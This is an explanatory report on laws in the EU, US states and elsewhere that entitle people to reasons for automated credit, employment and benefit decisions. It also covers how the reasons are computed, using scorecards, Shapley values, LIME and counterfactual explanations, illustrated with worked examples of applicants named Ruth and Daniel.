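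These cases depended on whether the human review was real, which an outsider can hardly find out. A driver who gets a letter saying "our team has reviewed your account" cannot tell whether the review took an hour or ten seconds. If the review was real, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised. A company that does not want to explain its model therefore has a reason to put a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person improves the decisions.

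Data protection authorities can also act without a lawsuit. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company nearly €500,000 after the company automatically rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit standing and failed to give them adequate reasons when they asked. A fine of that size makes ignoring such requests more expensive, at least where the authority has the staff to investigate complaints.

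### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's version of Article 22 would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions under certain conditions. It would also have loosened the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

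Today Ruth could argue that her Viennese bank does not need to decide by scorecard alone, because an employee could read her application in ten minutes. That argument would fail under the proposal. EDRi (2026), the position paper of a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality.

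In the Council, where the member states negotiate EU laws, the first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22 altogether, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed. The second draft restored part of the change in April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that draft, said the new text would keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but a recital would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automated processing is not the only way to make it. The third draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, took the same approach and kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

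The change would probably do little harm to the right to an explanation. Article 15 applies that right to the automated decisions described in Article 22, including those that an exception permits. If more lenders can lawfully decide by computer alone, more people will be able to ask for an explanation, but they could no longer argue that the lender should not have decided by computer alone.

A less prominent amendment, to the rules on access requests, could matter more. Controllers can already refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests. The Commission proposed letting them also refuse if somebody was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company in Dun & Bradstreet's position might then have argued that CK wanted a phone contract, not data protection. The Council's May draft is narrower, since the controller would have to demonstrate an abusive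 intention. Its example is somebody who makes a request hoping that the company will refuse it, so that she can demand compensation. People who do not know how an organisation reached its decision can hardly avoid making broad or exploratory requests, and EDRi wanted the law to say outright that such requests are not abusive for that reason alone.

The member states agreed on their joint position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations on the final text can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 and the 2025 ruling apply as they stand.

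## What do the newer laws and proposals require?

An organisation can avoid triggering the right that the Court of Justice recognised in 2025 by having an employee genuinely review each case before deciding. Several newer laws in Europe and the United States make this harder because they also cover decisions in which a computer only helped. They apply to jobs, insurance, schooling and public benefits as well as credit. The table compares five of them with California's rules, which apply only when a computer in effect decides alone. A deployer is an organisation that uses an automated system in its own work, which here means the organisation making the decision.

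| Law | Who must explain | Which decisions | Does human involvement end the duty? | What the explanation must cover | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Applies since 2 August 2026, with no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
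| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lender | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | No | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | None | National rules had to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Work platform, such as a delivery app | Decisions that an automated system takes or supports | No | The decision and the reasons for it, in writing for serious ones | No undue delay; for serious decisions, the day they take effect | National rules were due by 2 December 2026 |
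| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Deployer | Adverse outcomes that technology "materially influences" | No | The decision, the technology's role and the person's rights | 30 days | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Business | Significant decisions made without human involvement | Yes | The purpose, the logic and the outcome | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | In force; existing users have until 1 January 2027 |
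| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | Company that controls the data | Significant decisions that use profiling | No | The reason and, if feasible, what could change the result | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | In force since 31 July 2025 |

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Those listed in Annex III include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants, help decide who gets public benefits, or price life and health insurance. The European Commission's original proposal gave the people affected no right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that lawmakers added one, Article 86, late in the drafting. BEUC, a federation of more than 40 consumer organisations, had campaigned for it, and its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under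 AI decision making* (2026) describes the article as a success.

The current text of *Article 86*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and allows EU or national law to make further exceptions.

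If an employee of Ruth's Viennese bank reads her application, weighs it alongside the score and refuses her, the GDPR's right probably no longer applies. Article 86 still could, because the bank relied on the system's output. The bank would then have to explain more than the score. If the employee refused Ruth partly because Ruth's employer was about to close, that was a main element of the decision, even though no computer used it.

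It is uncertain how much a system must contribute to a decision for the right to apply. BEUC describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but the article doesn't contain that word. Sozialministerium (2025), a manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, points out that the article doesn't specify what information companies must give or how they should comply.

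Some older models may fall outside the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system, which suggest that the definition can exclude established statistical methods such as logistic regression. Ruth's scorecard is a logistic regression, so her bank could argue that it does not use AI and owes her nothing under the Act, while a competitor using a machine-learning model with 1,500 factors would have to explain its decisions.

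Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, Ruth would need to use the GDPR if the employee had merely signed off the score and Article 86 if he had thought about it, but she cannot tell which he did. BEUC wants official guidelines so that people do not get fragmented or contradictory information depending on which law they cite.

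It also argues that the Court's 2025 reading of "meaningful information" should carry over to the AI Act, which uses the same word. This is persuasive on how clear an explanation must be, but less so on how much it must contain, because the Court reasoned from the GDPR's right to contest a decision, and Article 86 comes with no such right. The AI Act does give Ruth a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if she thinks somebody has broken it.

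BEUC builds on that right to complain, arguing that an explanation must enable consumers to spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. Consumers would find it hard to spot these from an explanation of the main elements of one decision. If the bank told Ruth about her card balances, she still wouldn't know how it had tested its data. BEUC also makes more modest requests that would be easier to meet. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to promptly say why if they believe they owe no explanation.

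### Does the delay to December 2027 cover Article 86?

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards for companies were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start of Chapter III, Sections 1, 2 and 3, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The amendment does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. An unofficial copy of the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, still gives that date.

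For now, though, Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Article 6, the provision that makes a system on the list legally high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. When member states asked about this in December 2025, the European Commission replied in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that duties such as Article 86 may already apply but have no practical effect, because nobody is subject to them yet. That reply concerned the proposal, but the final law postpones the same three sections. Article 86 refers to *high-risk* systems listed in Annex III, and without Article 6 there are none. This makes it difficult for a lawyer to argue that Article 86 does not need Article 6 because it refers directly to Annex III.

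Article 111, a less prominent rule, could delay explanations for much longer. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new start date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, and the rule makes no exception for Article 86. If Ruth's bank introduced a machine-learning model in November 2027 and then didn't change its design, it might still owe her no explanation under the AI Act in 2032. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. Lenders rebuild their models from time to time, so many would lose the exemption sooner, though retraining the same design on newer data may not count as a significant change.

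Enforcement could be weak too. Member states had to choose their market surveillance authorities by August 2025, but about a year later only a few had told the Commission which body would be the contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or more, so each country decides the penalty for violating it.

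### Lenders and delivery apps

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, may offer more to people who are refused a loan. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. The applicant can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. When it refuses a loan, the lender must tell the applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the decision.

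The directive avoids most of the difficulties with Article 86. It covers automated processing, which includes a scorecard whether or not it is AI. It still applies when an employee reviews the decision, and it does not exempt older models. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so the directive will probably replace it for most consumer loans. Ruth's bank would still not have to justify its choice of factors.

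The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who get work through apps such as Uber. A platform must explain, orally or in writing, any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and give the worker a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the reasons. If it suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

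These rules require a platform to involve a person in the decision and still explain it. Uber would therefore have gained little by arguing, as it did in Amsterdam, that employees had reviewed the account closures.

Both laws are directives, which tell member states what their own laws must achieve. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a driver whose country missed the December 2026 deadline may have to wait for its parliament to act.

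### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The law would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, to assess the systems' impact every year, and to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that opponents called these requirements unworkable and argued that they would stifle innovation and burden small companies most. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump singled out the Colorado law and argued that state rules on algorithmic discrimination threatened American competitiveness. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had sought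 to join a challenge to a state AI law.

The replacement, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops the yearly assessments and the duty of care but keeps a duty to explain. It applies to technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits, meaning that the technology is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Having a person make the final choice therefore does not exempt a company. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin judges that this threshold is probably lower than the old one and notes that banks have lost the exemption they had under the 2024 act.

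When a covered decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also tell her how to get more information about the system and her data, and what she can do next. She can ask to see and correct the data, and to have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to another law firm's account, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), she can correct facts about herself but not the system's scores or predictions, and the company doesn't have to disclose its source code or trade secrets.

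The notice could contain no reasons at all. A company could write, "We have refused your application, and our scoring system's result was the main factor," which describes the decision and the technology's role in it but doesn't explain the result. Companies will need a way to find the principal factors behind the output, because the person who reconsiders a case must have enough information to understand them. Whether the first letter must also include these factors probably depends on the state attorney general, who has to adopt rules on the content of the notice by 1 January 2027. Ruth would get her reasons under federal law anyway, and her bank may be able to add Colorado's information to the same letter. The rules matter much more to a job applicant rejected by an employer's own software, because he usually has no federal right to reasons.

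The start date was not certain when the governor signed the law. Levi and Ghaemmaghami write that it depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine mentions only the lawsuit as a possible cause of delay. In May, xAI was planning to ask again for an injunction, this time against the replacement law. A court order from the earlier dispute also covers the new law, and it bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the two weeks after the ruling.

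Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duty, and individuals have no right to sue over it. The office can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 it must usually give a company 60 days to fix the problem first. Goodwin still expects the law to have a considerable effect. It argues that companies will probably keep many of the internal checks that the legislature removed from the law, so that they can explain their decisions and defend themselves against discrimination claims.

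### California and Minnesota

California's rules, which the state's privacy agency wrote and which took effect on 1 January 2026, are closer to the GDPR. On request, a business must explain why it used automated technology, how the technology processed the person's data to produce its output, and how the business used that output to decide. But the duty applies only if the technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. Earlier drafts also covered tools that helped people decide, but the agency narrowed the rules after business groups objected to their breadth and cost and Governor Gavin Newsom raised similar concerns.

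Like the GDPR, this gives companies an incentive to put a person at the end of the process, but California at least defines what that person must do. The reviewer has to know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so an employee who approves each result in ten seconds would not qualify.

Minnesota's law gives people more practical rights when a company uses profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, to help make a significant decision about them. They can question the result and learn the reason for it. If feasible, the company must also tell them what they might have done to get a different decision and what they might do to get one in future. They can also review the data and, if the company relied on inaccurate data, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered.

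Minnesota's law comes closer to requiring recourse than any other in the table. A company there could not just tell Ruth that her balances were too high; it would normally have to tell her how far to reduce them. But the actions it names have to change the result, not be sensible, so "move house" would be a correct answer under her scorecard. The law also doesn't specify what a company should tell someone whom no action could have helped.

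Ruth could not use Minnesota's law, which exempts banks and credit unions, against her bank. The law also does not protect people as employees or job applicants. California's rules do cover employment, but the privacy statute behind them exempts most of the personal data that federal financial privacy and credit-reporting laws regulate. In both states, the explanation for most lending decisions still comes from the federal notices.

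### Other countries

Most comparable laws elsewhere apply only when a computer decides alone. Quebec's law, among the clearest, has since September 2023 required a company that makes such a decision to tell the person so and, on request, to give the reasons and the main factors and parameters behind it. The law explicitly grants the right to an explanation of the outcome that the Court of Justice later inferred from the GDPR. Since March 2024, people in South Korea have been able to demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties.

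Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020, entitles people to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision. If a company withholds this information to protect trade secrets, the regulator may audit the system for discrimination but does not have to. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill with a broader right to explanation and sent it to the lower house.

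China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major impact on them, and refuse decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. The word "solely" appears only in the second right, so the right to an explanation may also cover decisions in which a person took part.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make many more decisions by computer alone, provided that they give people information about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get human intervention. It does not expressly require them to give reasons. British law has kept the GDPR's phrase about meaningful information on the logic involved, but the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling does not bind British courts, so anyone relying on it there would have to persuade a judge to follow it. India's data protection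 act entitles people to a summary of their data and how an organisation processes it, but not to information about a decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Convention 108+, a data protection treaty that the Council of Europe updated in 2018, has some of the broadest wording. As quoted in *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), it entitles people to learn, on request, the reasoning behind any data processing whose results an organisation applies to them. The right applies even when a person is involved in the decision, and Zuiderveen Borgesius judged it more generous than the GDPR. The updated treaty needs 38 ratifications to take full effect, and had a little over 30 by 2025.

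## How are the reasons for one decision worked out?

Most laws that entitle people to the main reasons for a decision do not tell organisations how to find them. A lender with a scorecard can find them by subtraction, while a lender with a large machine-learning model needs software to produce a post hoc explanation. Both methods involve choices, and different choices can give the same person different true reasons.

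Suppose Daniel applies for a credit card and scores 78, where the cut-off is 80. The lender's scorecard has four factors. One is recent credit inquiries, which is how many times lenders have checked his credit file in the past six months because he applied for credit.

| Factor | Daniel's points | Most points available | Average of all applicants | Lost against the maximum | Lost against the average |
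|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Debt | 25 | 40 | 28 | 15 | 3 |
| Length of employment | 5 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 8 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 78 | 140 | 97 | 62 | 19 |

If the lender compares Daniel's points with the maximum, his main problem is length of employment, but if it compares them with the average, his main problem is payment history. Inquiries rank last in both comparisons, yet the 2 points he lost on them would have been enough to get him the card.

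### Points lost on a scorecard

The simplest method compares the applicant with a reference. If p is the number of points he got for a factor and r is the number the reference got, then

points lost = r − p

and the lender reports the factors with the largest losses. Ruth's bank did this with the maximum as its reference. That is a demanding standard, since even the average applicant loses 20 of the 30 points for employment. Factors with many points that few people earn will tend to come first in everybody's letter, whether or not the applicant is unusual.

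The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at the cut-off or slightly above it. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either. Ruth's bank could rely on that last provision only if comparison with the maximum produced much the same list of reasons as comparison with one of the averages.

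The two official methods can also give different main reasons. Suppose applicants who scored between 80 and 82 averaged 43 points for payment history, 22 for debt, 9 for employment and 7 for inquiries. Daniel is 4 points below them on employment and 3 below on payment history, but ahead on the other two. Employment is now the main reason again, so his lender could put either factor first and still follow the commentary.

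Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that both methods identify the factors on which an applicant is weakest, rather than the near misses he could most easily fix, and that neither measures the distance to the cut-off itself. They see a case for reporting the weakest factors, because an applicant who hears only about the easy fixes may never learn what counted most against him. They also say it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

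### Shapley values

Subtraction works because a scorecard only adds up points. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, notes that working out the reasons becomes harder when factors interact, even in an otherwise simple model. Suppose Daniel's lender takes a further 6 points from anyone who both uses more than half of their card limits and has been in their job for less than a year. Daniel meets both conditions, so he would score 72. Neither debt nor employment alone accounts for the extra 6 points.

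One way to divide the points is to start with a reference applicant who has average points on every factor, avoids the penalty and scores 97. The lender then changes this applicant's factors to Daniel's one at a time and records how the score changes. If employment changes first, it lowers the score by 5 points, and debt then lowers it by 9 because it triggers the penalty. If debt changes first, it lowers the score by 3, and employment then lowers it by 11. Averaged over all possible orders, employment lowers the score by 8 points and debt by 6, so each accounts for half of the penalty.

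These averages are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players in a game. The general formula for factor j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out j, where n is the total number of factors and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have Daniel's values and the rest have the reference's values. The second bracket is the change in the score when factor j switches to Daniel's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before j. Nair and colleagues favour this version, called Baseline Shapley, because the lender only has to run its model on mixtures of two applicants.

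Splitting the penalty evenly is a convention. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe someone who believes a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. They ask whether that belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both. Shapley's rule assigns half to each, but Daniel could not learn from a separate number for each factor that fixing either one removes the whole penalty.

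On the original scorecard, without the penalty, the order makes no difference. Each of Daniel's Shapley values is his points for that factor minus the average points for it: −10 for payment history, −3 for debt, −5 for employment and −1 for inquiries. They add up to −19, the difference between his score and the average score.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on Shapley's rule to create SHAP, which has become one of the most widely used explanation methods. It is a form of feature attribution, meaning that it gives each factor a share of the responsibility for a score. They showed that Shapley values are the only such shares that meet three conditions:

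- The shares add up to the difference between the model's score and a base value.
- A missing factor gets a share of zero.
- If the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much to the score in every combination, that factor's share does not fall.

This result holds only after somebody has decided what "missing" means, so it does not show that SHAP gives the one correct answer, as people sometimes assume. Most models cannot run with a blank in place of Daniel's length of employment, so SHAP uses the model's average score across the values that the missing factors might have. Strictly, this average should cover only people who share the facts already known about Daniel, but users often assume that the factors are unrelated and average over everyone.

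The assumption can change the numbers. Suppose people employed for as short a time as Daniel average 46 points for payment history instead of 50. In the strict version, learning about his job first lowers his expected score by 9 points, of which 5 are for the job itself and 4 are for the worse payment record that usually goes with it. In the simplified version, it lowers the score by 5.

SHAP also ignores the cut-off, so it explains why a score differs from the average rather than why it was too low. If another lender used the same scorecard with a cut-off of 110, it would refuse an applicant who scored 100, but her Shapley values would add up to plus 3 because she scored 3 points above average. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing refused applicants with real applicants who passed, though it acknowledges that Shapley's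 rule does not determine which of those to choose.

An exact calculation also takes a lot of computing, because it needs a score for every combination of factors, which is 16 for Daniel's four factors but more than a billion for thirty. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* reduces the number by grouping related factors into six blocks, which require 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. But the lender cannot tell from a bad result for the card debt block what to write in its notice, because the applicant may have a high balance, a low limit or a high share of the limit in use. The lender cannot solve this by calculating a value for each factor and adding them up, because the total generally differs from the value for the block.

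### A simple model around one person

LIME, which came out a year before SHAP, imitates the complicated model near one person instead of dividing up the score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, because the software only needs to feed in facts and read off the results. It works in four steps:

1. The software makes thousands of variations on the applicant by changing some of his facts.
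2. It runs each variation through the lender's model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the variations that are most like him.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of factors, K.

The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. If f is the lender's model and g is the simple one, the software looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

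where z is a variation on the applicant. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), in which D is the distance between z and the applicant, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues report that with 5,000 variations, a laptop can explain one prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds.

If the software makes its variations by swapping Daniel's answers for average ones, it will get almost the same numbers as SHAP, because the scorecard works by addition and a simple formula can copy that. With K set at two, it would report payment history and length of employment. For more complicated models the two methods usually differ. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values only if it weights the variations in a particular way. With four factors, each variation that keeps one or three of Daniel's own answers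 must count twice as much as each one that keeps two. SHAP's general-purpose version uses these weights to estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations, so it can handle models with too many factors for an exact calculation.

The user of LIME also has to choose σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood the simple model covers. In Ruth's address row, this choice can change the apparent effect of staying longer. If nearly all the weight falls on variations inside her own 27-point band, time at an address appears to make no difference. If the neighbourhood also includes people who have just moved, who get 39 points, the fitted line slopes down and staying longer appears to lower the score. If it extends to people who have stayed for twenty years, who also get 39, the line slopes up.

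Ruth's bank can see the true pattern in its scorecard, but a lender with an inscrutable model may see only the fitted line. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that such an approximation can mislead people who do not know where it stops being reliable. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is very irregular even close to the applicant, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. Their software can estimate how well the formula fits, and a lender could pass that estimate on.

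### The smallest change that would have worked

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggested telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Two of the three had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, but they proposed this as a kind that organisations could give anyway. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. The Court of Justice later accepted that an answer of this kind could be enough in CK's case.

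To find one, the software searches for a set of altered facts, x′, that minimises

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real facts, f is the model and y′ is the score he needs. The first part is large when the altered facts miss that score, and the second part measures how far they are from the real ones. The software raises λ until the result is close enough to the target. This is much like training a model in reverse. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model, whereas this search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the person.

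The difficult part is the distance, d, because months in a job and percentages of a card limit have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where k runs over the factors. MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for time in a job, the lender finds the median time among the people in its data, works out how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. A change of six months then counts as small if people's times in a job vary a lot, and as large if they are nearly all the same. Adding up the changes in this way also favours answers that alter only one or two factors, which are easier to understand.

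A card application needs a score of at least 80, so the software has to find the smallest change that would raise Daniel's score to that level. The table shows the nearest change in each factor that would earn him more points.

| Factor | Daniel now | Change needed | Points gained | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last late payment | 9 months | 24 months | 10 | 12 months | 1.25 |
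| Share of card limits in use | 60% | 50% | 7 | 20 percentage points | 0.50 |
| Time in present job | 6 months | 12 months | 5 | 30 months | 0.20 |
| Inquiries in past six months | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

Any one of the four changes would be enough for approval. By this measure, the nearest is six more months in Daniel's job, so the letter would say, "If you had been in your job for a year, we would have approved your application." The reason given could change even if Daniel and the scorecard stayed the same. If the lender measured distance by the points gained, the letter would cite inquiries instead. If the lender's customers were mostly young and the MAD for time in a job were 8 months, the distance for employment would rise to 0.75, and the letter would cite card debt.

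Wachter and colleagues found the same effect with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they asked what would have to change to get an average prediction. One student's prediction was slightly above average. With a distance that ignored the scale of each factor, the main change was a fall in her grade average from 3.1 to 1.5. With the MAD distance, her grade average stayed the same and her exam score fell from 39 to 34.

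In Wachter and colleagues' examples, the software changed the Black students' race to white as well as changing their exam scores, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But they caution that an explanation that leaves race out does not prove race was irrelevant, because each explanation shows only one way of getting a different result. They suggest giving people several explanations.

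### Choosing among true reasons

Lenders faced the same problem before this software existed. Taylor (1980) showed this in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* with the example of an applicant who was refused credit because he was one point short. Selbst and Barocas agree that in one sense every factor was a principal reason for his refusal, but they object that choosing arbitrarily among equally valid reasons defeats the purpose of a specific notice.

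The newer methods are less arbitrary only because they follow a rule when choosing reasons. Daniel could have gained the 2 points he needed on any of the four factors, and the scorecard doesn't single out one as the real reason. SHAP ranks the factors by their distance from an average, and the counterfactual search ranks them by the size of the change needed. Somebody at the lender, or at the company that wrote its software, had to choose that average or the unit for measuring the change.

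The number of reasons given also matters, sometimes more than the method. If Daniel's lender gives one reason, that reason will be employment or payment history, depending on the reference. If the lender gives two without ranking them, the letter is the same for both references. If the lender gives four, the most that is helpful according to the commentary, Daniel sees every factor in the scorecard and finally learns about the inquiries, but he cannot tell which factor mattered most.

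Some laws narrow the choice of method. Minnesota law requires an explanation of what could have changed the result, which calls for something like a counterfactual. Regulation B requires the factors that counted most against the applicant, which suits points lost or Shapley values. Barocas and colleagues argue that the two kinds of explanation have different aims, and that people rarely discuss the choice between them. A counterfactual can help applicants plan, but because it emphasises what is easy to change, it may hide that a decision turned mainly on something they cannot change.

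Barocas and colleagues also identify four assumptions that both kinds of explanation depend on. One is that a person can do something to change one factor while everything else stays the same. Suppose Daniel's one inquiry is five months old. He might read "no inquiries in the past six months" as advice to reapply in a few weeks, but the lender's check for this application will normally count as a new inquiry, so he would have to wait six months and apply nowhere else. If he moved to a better-paid job to improve his finances, he would lose his points for employment.

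The second assumption is that the training data can show which changes are comparable. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equate $5,000 of income with a year in a job, and a competitor whose data equate $10,000 with the same year. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for the applicant to get a raise or stay in a job for another year, which varies from person to person.

The third is that only this decision matters. An applicant who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job would be foolish to turn down the job to get a credit card, but the lender's software has no access to information about the insurance.

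The last assumption is that the model stays the same, scores applicants higher for every step in the recommended direction and gives only a yes or a no. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so Daniel might make the change and find that the lender now uses a different one. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should make lenders honour a counterfactual even if the model has changed. A model may score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so somebody who waits too long does worse. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could describe the change that would get an applicant an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheap one.

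Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that organisations state which of these assumptions hold. In their example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account learns that she would have got a loan if she had had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, and assumes that the advice will still apply when she is 34 and that saving more than $14,000 cannot hurt. With a complex model, either assumption could be wrong. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, advises the applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks and warns that this will work only as long as she does not open a checking account. The warning is useful, but she may well wonder why a checking account would count against her.

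A lender could also try to choose the most useful reason for each applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that it would then need to know about her health, family and plans, which is more than most people want a lender to know. It could instead give her many explanations and let her choose, but with enough of them she could work out the model, which most lenders want to keep secret.

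## Do the stated reasons match what the model did?

Ruth's bank can check its letter against the rows of its scorecard, but a lender whose model has 1,500 factors has no such rows. That lender must either trust the software that produces its reasons or test them another way. The CFPB warned in 2022 that lenders must be able to validate such reasons, but it did not say how.

### Testing reasons without a full account of the model

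Researchers can test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. For example, they can build a model that decides only by race and check whether the method ranks race first. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such a model from the records of defendants in Florida. For one defendant, the explanation method LIME correctly gave race a weight of −0.42 and the other factors an average weight of zero. But a method that works on a model that uses one factor may still fail on a lender's model that uses hundreds.

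Another test removes the factors that the explanation ranks highest and retrains the model. If those factors mattered, the new model should predict less well. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often need explanations for models they have no access to, which rules this test out. The test can also mislead when factors overlap, because a model retrained without "card balance" may do just as well with "share of card limits in use".

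A tester who can run the model, even without understanding it, can also test a stated reason by changing the inputs. Suppose the reason given in a letter for Daniel's refusal is "length of employment", and he has been in his job for six months. She can change the entry to twelve months and see whether his score rises. But first she has to decide what the letter implies. The stated reason does not imply any particular score at twelve months, so an unchanged score would not prove the letter false.

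### Methods that disagree

Many data scientists run several methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it.

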